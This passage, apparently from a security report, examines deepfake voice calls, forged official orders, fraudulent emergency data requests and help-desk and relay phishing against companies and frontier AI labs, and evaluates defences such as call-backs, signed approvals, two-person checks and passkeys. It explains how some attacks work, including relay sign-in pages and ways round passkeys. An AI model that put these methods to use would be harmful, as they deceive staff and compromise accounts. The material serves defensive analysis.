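The Arup employee was suspicious, as were the employees who stopped the frauds at Ferrari and LastPass. The Ferrari executive tested the caller on something that only the real Vigna was likely to know, and the LastPass employee reported the messages through a channel the attacker did not control. The Arup employee looked for reassurance in the attacker's own meeting and was persuaded to pay.

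Ferrari's method is good but fragile. The executive had to think of the question during the call and be willing to quiz the boss, and an attacker who had already broken into Vigna's messages might have known the answer. The LastPass employee's reasoning takes less quick thinking, because "we do not do business on WhatsApp" is a rule anyone can apply, but it fails when executives break the rule themselves. The investment firm's separate operations department is the strongest of these defences because it worked after the deception had completely succeeded.

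The three cases cannot show how often such checks succeed, because companies have more reason to disclose a fraud they stopped than one they paid for. The attackers who targeted WPP kept the supposed chief executive off camera, and the Arup group relied on a recording. The 2026 indictment, however, describes calls in which AI imitated the chief executive to the employee. Attackers may have avoided live imitation because of a limitation in early 2024 that no longer applies.

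### How often it happens

Two surveys from September 2026 suggest that such attempts are common, though neither measures them well. The research and advisory company Gartner asked heads of information security about the previous 12 months. According to Markovic, 41 per cent reported at least one social engineering incident involving a deepfake in an audio call with an employee, and 36 per cent reported one in a video call. Older methods remain more widespread. *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) reports that 79 per cent had seen at least one incident of e-mail phishing or a related e-mail fraud.

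These are shares of organisations, not counts of the calls each one received. If deepfake calls arrived at random and at the same average rate *λ* at every organisation, the probability of at least one in a year would be 1 − *e*^(−*λ*). Setting this equal to 0.41 gives *λ* ≈ 0.53, or roughly one audio incident every two years. Attackers surely prefer some companies to others, and an uneven rate would imply a higher average. The same formula applied to the 79 per cent gives only about 1.6 e-mail incidents a year, which is far too low for a count of phishing messages. Security chiefs may be reporting only incidents serious enough to reach them. The survey is therefore consistent with deepfake calls being either rare or fairly regular at a given company.

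Pindrop's figures are more alarming. It surveyed more than 250 US security leaders, and 74 per cent said they had encountered a suspected deepfake attack in the past year (Palmer, 2026, *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns*). About a quarter of those affected reported costs of at least $1 million, and nearly half reported $500,000 or more. Pindrop sells software that detects fake voices, so it benefits when companies fear them. Gartner has a similar but weaker incentive, because it sells advice to the executives it surveys.

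The result is weaker still because it counts suspected deepfakes, which nobody had to confirm. People often mistake genuine voices for fakes, as Müller and Choong found, so some of the suspected deepfakes may have been real colleagues with bad connections, or ordinary fraudsters using their own voices. The result also leaves out deepfakes that nobody noticed, since security chiefs could not report them.

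The costs are equally hard to interpret. Pogorelec (2026), in *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one*, explains that they include repairs and staff time as well as stolen money, and that the figures cover organisations that only suspected an attack. Palmer describes the $1 million both as a total and as the result of a single incident. Taken literally, a quarter of 74 per cent means that between one in six and one in five of the companies surveyed spent or lost at least $1 million on deepfakes in a year. Although companies do hide losses, it seems more likely that respondents counted generously than that companies hid losses on this scale.

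Pogorelec also reports that 49 per cent of the affected organisations described follow-on cyberattacks, including ransomware. If even part of that is accurate, attackers already use fake calls to get into computer systems as well as bank accounts, and access to computer systems is the greater concern for an AI lab. Neither survey's headline figures are specific to AI companies.

### From bank transfers to model weights

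Frontier labs' finance departments pay very large bills for chips, electricity and data centres. The methods used in the Arup fraud and the alleged $129 million scheme could be used against them unchanged. There appears to be no public case of a frontier lab losing money this way, but there is no obvious reason why a lab's accountants would be harder to deceive than a bank's.

Model weights are harder to steal by impersonating an executive than money is. Finance staff send money to outside accounts every day, a chief executive could plausibly want a payment made quickly, and often only one or two people need to agree. Once they approve the payment, the bank delivers the money and the theft is complete. Copying weights to an outsider is a rare and technical task. The attacker needs someone who can read the files, and then a way to move a very large amount of data out of the company without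 setting off an alarm. If the chief executive called an engineer to ask for a copy of the best model on an unfamiliar server, the engineer would have good reason to find the request bizarre, even if the voice sounded exactly right.

Arup lost $25 million without a break-in, and Rob Greig said that nobody had compromised its systems. Stealing model weights is different because they are inside a lab's computer systems, and persuasion alone will seldom get them out. An attacker would more plausibly use deception to get a login or a change in permissions, as intruders did in the 2023 breaches at the software company Retool and the casino operator MGM Resorts, and would then have technical work to do. The fraud cases show that the deception can succeed, but they are not evidence that the technical work would.

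Success rates from executive fraud do not carry over to attacks on labs either. A fraudster who fails at 99 companies out of 100 can still make millions from the last one, but an attacker who wants frontier weights has only a few labs to choose from. That attacker can, however, try many people at one lab, and the small individual risks add up, as in Nevo's example of the 50 employees. With 100 employees and an independent 1 per cent chance of fooling each, the chance of fooling at least one is about 63 per cent. The 1 per cent is illustrative and comes from the low end of the estimate for the alleged scheme. The attempts would also stop being independent once an employee reported one to the security team, as the LastPass employee did, because the team could warn everyone else. Prompt reporting is therefore more useful to a lab under repeated attack than to one of several thousand companies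 that each receive a single e-mail.

Some of the differences favour the defender. A rule that delayed every payment by a day would annoy suppliers and staff, and executives would soon demand exceptions. Exports of weights are rare enough that a lab could delay all of them, require two-person approval, and have the second person make a call-back check, with little disruption to ordinary work. Reviewers would also have few exports to examine, whereas the department that saved the New York investment firm had to pick out one bad payment among many good ones.

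Other differences favour the attacker. Arup learned of its loss within about two weeks because the money was missing from its account, and a bank can sometimes stop or recover a transfer. A lab may never notice that someone has copied its weights, and discovering the deception afterwards would be much less useful because the lab cannot get the copy back.

Requests for secrecy may also work better on lab staff than on accountants. The fake finance chief at Arup cited a secret transaction, and the group in the alleged $129 million fraud and Ferrari's caller both cited confidential deals. This gave employees a reason not to ask a colleague, who might have spotted the fraud at once. At most companies such a request is unusual enough to be a warning sign, but labs do keep projects from their own staff, so an engineer may hear "don't discuss this with your team" from genuine managers. A lab can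 keep its secrets and still have a rule that no project is too confidential for a call-back check or a second authorised person's approval.

Payment fraud most closely resembles attacks that target the small tasks lab employees do all day, such as resetting an account, adding someone to a shared folder or explaining a result to a colleague. These tasks are as quick and routine as a bank transfer, and one person can often complete them alone. They usually receive less scrutiny than a transfer, since few companies require a second person's approval before an engineer answers a technical question. The fraud cases are therefore a better guide to how a lab might lose research secrets or a login than to how it might lose its model weights.

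## False instructions that could change a lab's decisions, and how to check them

A forged message from someone in authority might also persuade a lab's staff to withdraw a model, disclose a user's data or give the wrong organisation access to a restricted system. There appears to be no public case of a frontier lab changing a decision because of a forged instruction, so the risk is inferred from how labs make decisions and from deceptions that have worked on other companies. In the closest case involving a lab's name, hackers approached US policy researchers and then tried to get into their cloud accounts, rather than to change a lab's decision (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*).

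### What a forged message could change

An attacker would choose whom to impersonate based on the decision they wanted to change. Someone posing as the chief executive or a board member could tell an engineer to add a "partner" to the organisations allowed to use a restricted model, or to stop a training run because the board has concerns. Someone claiming to be an official could demand that the lab hand over a user's records or withdraw a model. Someone claiming to be a researcher at a rival lab could warn of a dangerous flaw, which would be believable because AI companies do send each other such warnings. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) in Anthropic's new model Fable 5 and promptly told Anthropic.

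The harm from a false instruction depends partly on whether the lab can reverse the result. Training software regularly saves its progress, so a lab that stops a run on a false order loses mainly time and can restart the run later. Stopping a run on 100,000 chips for a day would waste $4.8 million, at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. A lab can also switch a wrongly withdrawn model back on, but it cannot retrieve user data it has disclosed or a model it has published for download.

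A false security alarm may do more damage than a false order, because an emergency gives staff a good reason to skip ordinary procedure. They might reissue logins in bulk, shut down systems they think an intruder controls, or admit unvetted outside investigators. Even if they do none of this, investigating the false alarm takes the security team away from real problems.

### The genuine order to withdraw Fable 5

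The order that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026 was genuine, but it shows how much a lab may do within hours because of an official letter. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, citing an unexplained "national security threat". A formal letter followed at 5:21 p.m., also without specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. It also asked Amazon's cloud unit to revoke access in all regions, LBC reported. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 about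 two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls, according to Bove (2026).

A forger would want to copy much of this, including the short deadline, the threat of penalties and the lack of stated reasons. The Commerce Department does not publish letters of the kind it probably used, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so a recipient can't check a letter against a public copy. Lab staff also now know that a sudden, unprecedented demand can be real.

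Even so, a forged letter would probably not have worked. Officials had talked with Anthropic for hours that Friday but failed to get it to pull the model, which prompted the formal letter, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic's leaders talked to the administration again once they heard that export rules were coming. They would have discovered a forgery as soon as they mentioned it to the real officials.

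Smaller requests may meet less resistance, because a decision about one customer needs fewer people and attracts less attention than withdrawing a model from the public. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked the company some weeks earlier to cut off one global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and that Anthropic quickly did so. Nothing suggests that Anthropic failed to check the request.

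Such requests are also becoming less unusual. Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the government. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that it had started with a limited preview at the government's request. Each genuine request makes a forged one look less strange. However, regular contact also means the lab knows more officials it can call to check a request.

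### Impostors posing as US officials

In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal, with a display name that looked like an official e-mail address, and used AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The State Department thought the impostor probably wanted information or access to accounts.

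One official called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*), and Goldman (2025), in *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease*, found no public evidence that the messages had fooled anyone. But five failures are too few to show that such attempts rarely work. If each recipient had a 20 per cent chance of believing the impostor, all five would still have disbelieved him about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

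A month earlier, the government had been investigating someone who imitated Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. Biometric Update's *AI voice deepfake of US Secretary of State triggers global security alert* reports that the impostor asked for money and a list of possible presidential pardons. Asking for the list is about as close as these cases come to government decisions, and it was still a request for information. An analyst whom Goldman interviewed warned that AI imitation could influence diplomatic decisions, but what is known of the Rubio messages suggests an attempt to steal information or accounts.

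The FBI warned in May 2025 that impostors were building rapport with their targets and then sending a harmful link, supposedly to move the conversation to another app. By December it had traced the activity back to 2023. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) lists requests for login codes, copies of passports, money transfers and introductions to people the target knew. Some impostors offered a meeting with the president or a possible seat on a company's board.

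The introductions should worry a lab most, because an executive who would ignore a stranger claiming to work at the White House may well take the call if a trusted former colleague introduces them. The colleague may sincerely believe the official is real.

### Forged emergency requests for user data

Criminals have repeatedly used forged police requests to influence technology companies' decisions, so these cases are a closer precedent than the Rubio messages. US police normally need a subpoena, court order or warrant to get a customer's records. When someone may die or be seriously injured, they can instead send an emergency data request, asking the company to act at once without a court document. The company then has to weigh the risk that someone dies because it delayed against the risk of giving a home address to a criminal.

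The forgers often write from real police and government e-mail accounts, which they break into mostly through phishing or malware (Krebs on Security, 2024). One seller charged $1,000 to $3,000 per successful request and claimed to control government accounts from more than 25 countries.

Apple, Google, Meta and Twitter gave customers' data to people who sent forged emergency data requests, according to Engadget's *Hackers are reportedly using emergency data requests to extort women and minors*. Some of the forgers used the data to demand sexual images from their victims. In 2025 the US internet provider Charter Communications disclosed a customer's name, home address, phone numbers and e-mail address within minutes of receiving a forged police e-mail, according to Jacobs in *Hackers are pretending to be cops*. TechSpot reported that a member of the group responsible claimed it had made as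 many as 500 such requests, though people who sell stolen data have a reason to exaggerate.

Even a crude forgery can succeed. The digital rights group EFF described an impostor who sent a forged warrant from a private webmail account, left out a form that the state requires, and used the name of an officer who did not exist. Companies do catch some attempts. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024) reports that PayPal refused a forged international request that included a case number and cited a supposed child-trafficking investigation.

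The best available figure on how many requests are suspect comes from Kodex, a company that screens police requests for technology firms. It told Krebs on Security that 485 of the 1,597 emergency requests it had handled in 12 months, about 30 per cent, failed a second round of verification. Some of the 485 may have come from real officers who could not complete the process, and Kodex has a commercial interest in the figure because it sells the screening. The number of forgeries that passed is unknown. Criminals also advertise Kodex accounts, and a hijacked account with a long record of valid requests would benefit from the good rating Kodex gives such users.

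Labs hold the same kind of data, and conversations with a chatbot can be more revealing than an address. OpenAI takes police requests through Kodex. OpenAI reported receiving one emergency request in the second half of 2024 and ten in the second half of 2025. It disclosed data in response to only one of those ten. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported no emergency requests for the second half of 2025. No public evidence shows that any of these requests was forged.

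OpenAI gets roughly one emergency request a week (28 in six months), few enough that it could telephone every agency concerned. Verizon, by contrast, received more than 36,000 in the second half of 2023, or nearly 200 a day, and it provided records in response to about 90 per cent of all police demands.

OpenAI (2026) requires an emergency request to name the officer, describe the danger and explain why there is no time for a court order. A forger can invent all of that, so the requirements help mainly by giving a reviewer facts to check. For government demands to remove content, the policy requires an official government e-mail address, which is what the criminals sell. OpenAI also assesses the legal basis of such demands, which should stop careless forgeries.

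### Which decisions are exposed

Attackers can most easily misdirect a decision that is urgent, secret, made by few people and hard to reverse. Urgency keeps the target from asking others, as secrecy did in the executive frauds, and a small group gives the attacker fewer people to fool. Labs do not publish who approves which decisions, so the ratings here are estimates.

| Decision | Urgent | Secret | Few people | Hard to reverse |
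|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing user data in an emergency | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Responding to a security alarm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Giving an organisation access to a restricted model | Sometimes | Often | Often | Partly |
| Halting a training run | Sometimes | Often | Often | No |
| Withdrawing a public model | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Publishing a model for download | No | Until release | No | Yes |

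A lab's release decisions are mostly safe from false instructions because groups make them over days or weeks. Anthropic, the US government and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, and one e-mail in the chief executive's name could hardly have replaced that work.

The argument is weaker when the whole group relies on one person's account of an outside event. If the general counsel reports a government order, colleagues will discuss how to comply, but each may assume that the general counsel has checked the letter, and nobody may phone the department to confirm it. A meeting also doesn't help if the attacker impersonates the other participants, as happened at Arup. Many consequential choices never reach a group, including most of those in the upper half of the table.

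### Call-backs and code phrases

There is little data on how well any check stops forged instructions, so the case for each rests mainly on how it works. A call-back check confirms the request with whoever controls the phone or account already on file. It usually takes a few minutes and is somewhat awkward, but it can take several hours if the executive is on a plane. To verify a message supposedly from an official, the FBI advises finding a number independently of the message, and the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025) also recommends using channels confirmed earlier. Android Authority reported that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, has urged technology companies to adopt call-backs for police data requests.

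Replying to the original e-mail does not count as a call-back, because a thief who controls the police officer's account will receive the reply. Attackers can also control accounts the lab has on file. *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), from the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned that Russian intelligence had taken over individual messaging accounts, with current and former US officials among the targets. Checking a Signal message by telephone is therefore safer than checking it on Signal. The employee should also repeat the exact request, because an executive who hears "Did you write to me about the release?" may say yes while thinking of another message.

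A code phrase shows that the caller knows a secret the two sides agreed on earlier. It works during the call, even if the caller has lost their usual phone, and costs almost nothing. The FBI recommends that families use one. At a lab, it would suit a few executives and their assistants better than a thousand employees, because a phrase that everybody knows will soon leak to outsiders.

The phrase isn't tied to a particular request, so anyone who learns it can use it to ask for anything. An attacker might read it in a chat message, or get it by first phoning the executive and pretending to be the employee. The executive and the employee should therefore agree on the phrase in person, keep it out of writing and replace it after use. The check also fails if the employee excuses a senior caller who has forgotten the phrase.

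### Signed approvals

A digital signature ties an approval to the exact text of a request. The approver's device calculates the signature from the text and a private key, which is a long secret number stored on the device. The company's software then checks the signature against the text, using a matching public key that the company keeps on file. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the text.

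A valid signature proves that the approver's key signed this exact request, which neither a call-back nor a code phrase can do. The signed text should include a date and a unique number, or an attacker could submit an old approval again. Most of the work is engineering. The software that grants access or publishes a model has to refuse unsigned requests, and someone has to issue keys and replace lost ones. Outsiders are harder to include, because a lab will probably not have a key on file for a government department that is sending it a first order. The lab still needs a call-back for those requests.

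Signatures fail when an executive believes a false story and signs something because of it, since the signature is genuine. They also fail if an attacker steals an unlocked device or persuades a help desk to register a new key in the executive's name. Forgers will also try to get a company to accept an unsigned message as an exception, and signatures give no protection when it does.

### When two approvers count as one

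Two-person approval shows that two authorised people consented. It takes up the second person's time and can be slow at night. How well it protects against forgery depends almost entirely on whether the two people make their mistakes independently.

Suppose two people must approve a request, and each accepts 2 per cent of forged requests. If their errors are independent, the probability that both accept a forgery is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or one in 2,500. If the second person approves whatever the first approves, the probability stays at 2 per cent.

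Most offices are somewhere in between. Let *c* be the share of cases in which the second person follows the first without checking. The joint risk is then 0.02 × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.02). If the second person skips the check in just one case in ten (*c* = 0.1), the joint risk is 0.24 per cent, about six times the figure for independent checks. At *c* = 0.5 it is 1.02 per cent.

Both approvers can make the same mistake even if neither defers to the other, because some forgeries are better than others. Suppose 96 per cent of forgeries fool nobody and the remaining 4 per cent fool each approver half the time. Each person's average error is still 2 per cent, but the chance that both accept a forgery is 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 per cent. Reading the same letter more carefully won't help much. The second approver needs different evidence, which they could get by phoning the department while the first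 examines the legal basis.

If a lab receives 100 forged requests, the chance that at least one gets through is about 4 per cent when each has a 0.04 per cent chance of getting past both approvers, and about 87 per cent when each has a 2 per cent chance. To keep the approvals independent, a lab can hide the first decision from the second approver and choose someone from another department. The person making the request must not choose the second approver. In the alleged $129 million fraud, the false chief executives did so by supplying the lawyer.

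### Compulsory delay

A waiting period gives the real executive time to see a notification and object, and gives staff time to make the other checks, but it doesn't verify the sender. For illustration, if people discover forgeries at a constant rate, after 12 hours on average, they would discover about 8 per cent of them during a one-hour delay and about 86 per cent during a 24-hour delay. A delay doesn't help if the only notification goes to the employee whom the attacker has already convinced.

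Delay is the most harmful check in a real emergency. Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond to the government's first demand, and the letter that evening threatened criminal and civil penalties. A lab could reasonably require a long delay before publishing a model but let staff pause a training run or withdraw a public model immediately, because they can reverse either step if the order turns out to be false.

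Even an hour's delay in answering an emergency data request might lead to a death. A lab can preserve the data at once, so that nobody can delete it, and disclose it only after calling the police agency on a number the lab found independently. OpenAI's policy allows it to preserve data for up to 90 days at an agency's request. Matt Donahue, a former FBI agent who founded Kodex, told Krebs on Security that a forger may first ask for something harmless, such as freezing an account, to build trust before asking for more. A lab should therefore check the later request for disclosure as if it came from a stranger.

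## Taking over staff accounts through help desks and fake sign-in pages

An attacker can take over an employee's account by deceiving either the employee or the people who maintain the account. In a help-desk attack, the attacker phones support staff, pretends to be an employee who has lost a phone or forgotten a password, and asks for a reset. In a relay attack, the attacker usually pretends to work in support, and sends the employee to a copy of the company's sign-in page that passes on whatever the employee types. A cloned voice can help with either attack, but few documented cases involve one.

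### One account, many systems

Most large companies use single sign-on, in which employees sign in to their work applications through one identity provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra. When an employee opens the chat program or the document store, the application sends the browser to the provider, which returns a digitally signed statement of who the user is. The application never handles the password. The company can set strict sign-in rules in one place and can cut off a departing employee's access with a single change.

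Anyone who controls an employee's account can open every application that employee can. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) describes intruders who used stolen sign-ins to reach companies' documents, customer records and support tickets. The intruders downloaded more than a million files from one victim.

A stolen password is usually not enough to get into an account, because most companies also ask for a second proof of identity (multi-factor authentication). This is often a six-digit code that changes about every 30 seconds, or a prompt on the employee's phone to approve the sign-in. A thief can still get in by persuading the employee to share the code or approve the prompt, or by persuading the help desk to register the thief's phone in place of the employee's.

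### Persuading the help desk

The most detailed public description of a help-desk attack comes from a lawsuit that the consumer goods company Clorox filed in July 2025 against Cognizant, which had run its help desk since 2013. Clorox alleges that in August 2023 a criminal phoned the desk, asked for credentials and received them with "no authentication questions asked", according to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025). It also alleges that help-desk workers repeatedly ignored its password reset rules, The Record reported. Clorox wants $380 million, including $49 million for direct repairs. Cognizant called Clorox's own security "inept" and said it had done the limited help-desk work it was contracted to do, according to CPO Magazine.

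If Clorox is right, the control that failed was a written rule that a help-desk worker could skip. McWalters (2026) points out in *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter* that companies commonly judge help-desk workers by how quickly they finish calls, which rewards a fast reset over a careful check. Software that blocks a reset until the worker completes the check would be safer than a rule.

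The retailer Marks and Spencer seems to have faced a better-prepared impostor. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs that the intruders got in on 17 April 2025 through "sophisticated impersonation" (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He said they "appeared as an individual, with their details", and that a third party was involved. Personal details are a poor test of identity because an attacker can collect them from earlier data breaches or professional networking sites. The company noticed the intruders two days later, but by then they had done so much damage that it had to rebuild its systems.

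Databarracks' *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026) notes that press reports linked the entry to a service desk run by Tata Consultancy Services, which found no sign that anyone had compromised its own systems. Both could be true, because a worker who resets a password for an impostor gives away the customer's account without the service desk's own computers being touched.

Marks and Spencer stopped selling online for 46 days and estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance. Its chairman, Archie Norman, put the loss from the closed website at roughly £10 million a week, or about £66 million over the 46 days, so most of the damage must have had other causes, such as disruption in shops and the long rebuilding. The company had shut down many of the affected systems itself to contain the intruders.

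MGM Resorts, which runs casinos and hotels, suffered a similar disruption in September 2023. In its October filing to investors, MGM estimated that the disruption reduced that month's operating earnings by about $100 million and added less than $10 million in one-time costs. MGM did not explain in the filing how the criminals got in. The usual account is that a caller talked the help desk into a reset, and Hotel Dive called it an "alleged social engineering attack".

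Support workers can also be the targets of relay attacks. Larsen's *Tracking the Raccoon* describes a group that targeted several dozen large companies, mainly through their outsourcing firms. The group used live chat to send employees to fake Okta pages. A support worker's account is especially useful to an attacker if it can reset other people's accounts.

### Relaying a sign-in

A relay attack works because a password and a one-time code are just text, which the attacker can enter on the genuine site as the employee types it into the false page. If the genuine site asks for a code or an approval, the attacker makes the false page ask for the same thing. The employee sees a normal sign-in, and the attacker gets into the account. The attacker then usually registers their own device as a second factor so they can sign in again without the employee's help.

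The software company Retool published an unusually frank account of such an attack, which took place on 27 August 2023. Several employees received text messages, supposedly from the IT team, about a problem that could affect their health insurance. Retool had recently announced that it was moving its logins to Okta, so a message about signing in did not look odd. Nearly all the employees ignored the messages, but one logged in on a fake sign-in page.

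The attacker then phoned that employee, posing as a member of the IT team. Retool said the caller had deepfaked a real colleague's voice and knew the office floor plan, co-workers' names and the company's internal processes. The employee grew increasingly suspicious but still gave the caller one more code. With that code, the attacker added a device to the employee's Okta account and got into their Google account.

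The employee had been saving one-time codes to that Google account through a sync feature Google had recently added to its code-generating app. The attacker therefore got all the codes at once, including those for Retool's private network and customer support tools. Retool's several layers of security had come to depend on one account, and its administrators had no way to turn the feature off centrally. The attacker took over the accounts of 27 customers, all in the cryptocurrency industry. One of them, Fortress Trust, lost close to $15 million, according to CyberMaterial. Customers who ran Retool's software on their own machines were unaffected, because Retool had designed that version not to trust its cloud service.

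The voice clone is the least certain part of the story. An analysis that Packet Storm reposted called it "completely unverified" and suggested that Retool might have wanted to distract from its reliance on codes that an employee can read out. The attack would probably have worked without a clone, because a stranger who knows the floor plan and the names of colleagues can plausibly pass for someone in IT, particularly where not everyone knows the IT staff by voice.

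### The campaigns of 2026

Relay attacks by telephone became an organised business in 2026. In January, Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, reported a growing number of these attacks, in which callers collected single sign-on passwords and codes through pages that imitated the target company's own (The Hacker News, 2026). The callers' methods matched those of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. Days earlier, ShinyHunters was reported to have prepared infrastructure to target more than 100 organisations, including Atlassian, Canva and Moderna, according to SecurityWeek, though this does not show that any of the attacks succeeded.

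The group that Larsen and colleagues studied, which called itself BlackFile, targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and the United Kingdom. It hired callers, who often rang employees' personal mobile phones and claimed that IT was moving everyone to passkeys or updating the sign-in system. That story gave employees a harmless explanation for any security alert they might receive during the call. The group's first demands were typically in the millions of dollars, but often fell to the low six figures when victims negotiated. Ampcus Cyber's *UNC6671 Runs Multi-Brand Vishing Extortion Against Financial and Legal Cloud Environments*, a summary of Google's research, puts the ransoms traced to the group at about $10.69 million.

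Arrests, exposure and website closures have not stopped these attacks, partly because the groups change their names. BlackFile announced in May that it was shutting down "under this name". Another group, whose victims' data used to appear on the ShinyHunters site, moved in November to a new site called INCEPTION, according to The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026). The group's fake pages mostly imitated help desks until October, when it switched to pages that seemed to come from the target's legal department. The security company Palo Alto Networks has counted more than 70 legal-themed web addresses since October, each made for a particular target.

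No frontier AI lab is among the dozen companies that SecurityWeek listed in January, or among the four that ThreatRoundup's *Inception Crew Phones Staff Onto Fake ‘Legal’ Okta Logins* (2026) picked out from INCEPTION's claimed victims. The closest to the AI industry is AMD, which designs chips for training and running AI models. Neither AMD nor the others had confirmed a breach. These lists are short, and most of the organisations that the groups targeted remain unnamed, including technology companies. The absence of AI labs is mildly reassuring because an extortion group has an obvious reason to name a famous lab that refuses to pay, but a lab that paid quickly might never appear on a list.

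### How much of the problem is phishing by phone

Mandiant's annual report gives the best available figures. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, based them on more than 500,000 hours of incident investigations in 2025, and SecurityWeek reported the separate breakdown for cloud services:

| How the intruders first got in | All intrusions | Cloud-related intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 32% | 6% |
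| Voice phishing | 11% | 23% |
| E-mail phishing | 6% | 15% |

Voice phishing was the most common way into cloud services, ahead of compromised third parties (17 per cent) and stolen credentials (16 per cent). Phishing by phone and e-mail together accounted for 38 per cent of cloud cases, more than six times the share of software flaws. Across all intrusions, however, software flaws were almost twice as common as both kinds of phishing combined. The difference makes sense because cloud providers fix most of the flaws in their services, while anyone with a working login can usually reach those services from anywhere.

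E-mail phishing accounted for 14 per cent of all intrusions in 2024 and its share has since fallen, according to Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). Software can filter e-mail before employees see it, but it has much less chance to intervene in a conversation on their own phones.

The 23 per cent is a share of successful intrusions, so it does not show how often a call succeeds. It also covers only the incidents that Mandiant investigated. SecurityWeek attributed it largely to two groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, so a few arrests could change it a lot. Kutscher did not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI, which fits the evidence that callers can succeed using their own voices.

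### How a passkey defeats the false page

A passkey replaces the password and code with the same kind of key pair that signed approvals use. When an employee sets one up, their device creates a private key *k*, which it keeps secret, and a public key *K*, which it gives to the genuine site. Nobody can feasibly work out *k* from *K*. Signing in then takes five steps:

1. The site sends a challenge *c*, a long random number that it will accept only once.
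2. The browser adds *o*, the address of the page that it is really connected to. The page cannot alter this.
3. The device looks for a passkey that belongs to that address. If it finds one, it asks the owner to unlock it with a fingerprint, face or PIN.
4. The device calculates a signature *s* = Sign(*k*, (*c*, *o*)) and returns it.
5. The site uses *K* to check the signature, and confirms that *c* is the challenge it just sent and that *o* is its own address.

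(The real message contains a few more fields, but these two do most of the work.)

Suppose an attacker runs a perfect copy of the sign-in page at a different address. The attacker can start a sign-in on the genuine site, receive *c* and pass it to the employee's browser. But the browser is connected to the false address, for which the device has no passkey, so the attempt ends at step 3. Even if a faulty device signed anyway, the signed message would contain the false address, so the genuine site would reject it at step 5. The attacker cannot change the address afterwards without invalidating the signature.

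A six-digit code is not tied to a web address as a passkey is, so it is the same wherever the employee types it. The employee can also read it out over the phone. A passkey gives them nothing comparable to read out, and its protection does not depend on them noticing that anything is wrong. This is a large advantage because people are bad at spotting a fake voice.

Attackers' behaviour suggests that passkeys work in practice too. According to The Hacker News, Okta found that the tools of the group behind the INCEPTION site were not designed to defeat passkeys. Okta separately described several groups that began setting up new credentials and resetting old ones after their targets adopted phishing-resistant sign-in methods. Okta sells such methods, but Google's investigators also recommend passkeys.

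Many companies have been slow to adopt passkeys. In a survey by Okta and Yubico, which makes security keys, 43 per cent of security professionals still used passwords to sign in at work, although 87 per cent knew about passkeys (Pogorelec, 2026, *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*). That may change quickly because, according to Infosecurity Magazine, Microsoft is making passkeys the default in Entra and plans to retire codes sent by text message and voice call by the end of 2026.

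### What a passkey leaves open

The simplest way to get around a passkey is to persuade its owner not to use it. Okta's *Threat actors* describes fake pages that make employees think their security key is faulty so that they will choose a code instead. This works only if the company still accepts codes. If a lab gives everyone passkeys but keeps passwords and codes as a fallback, signing in becomes more convenient, but a relay attack doesn't become much harder.

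Attackers can also register their own passkey on an employee's account. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) analyses a fake page that claimed to help Microsoft users set up a passkey. The steps on the page did nothing useful, but apparently kept the employee busy while the attacker, who had already got in with the employee's password and code, registered a passkey on the real account. Microsoft then sent a genuine e-mail confirming the new passkey, which the employee was expecting. As of July, Okta had not seen any Microsoft accounts compromised directly in this way. By September, researchers had traced compromises to fake passkey requests, according to *Fake passkey setup requests lead to Microsoft 365 account compromises* (Jadhav, 2026).

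Another group that Okta follows seems to work without a fake page. It looks for companies that let staff reset their own passwords from the public sign-in page. The attacker starts a reset while on the phone to an employee and persuades them to approve it. Even if the employee has a passkey, the reset process accepts a weaker form of verification.

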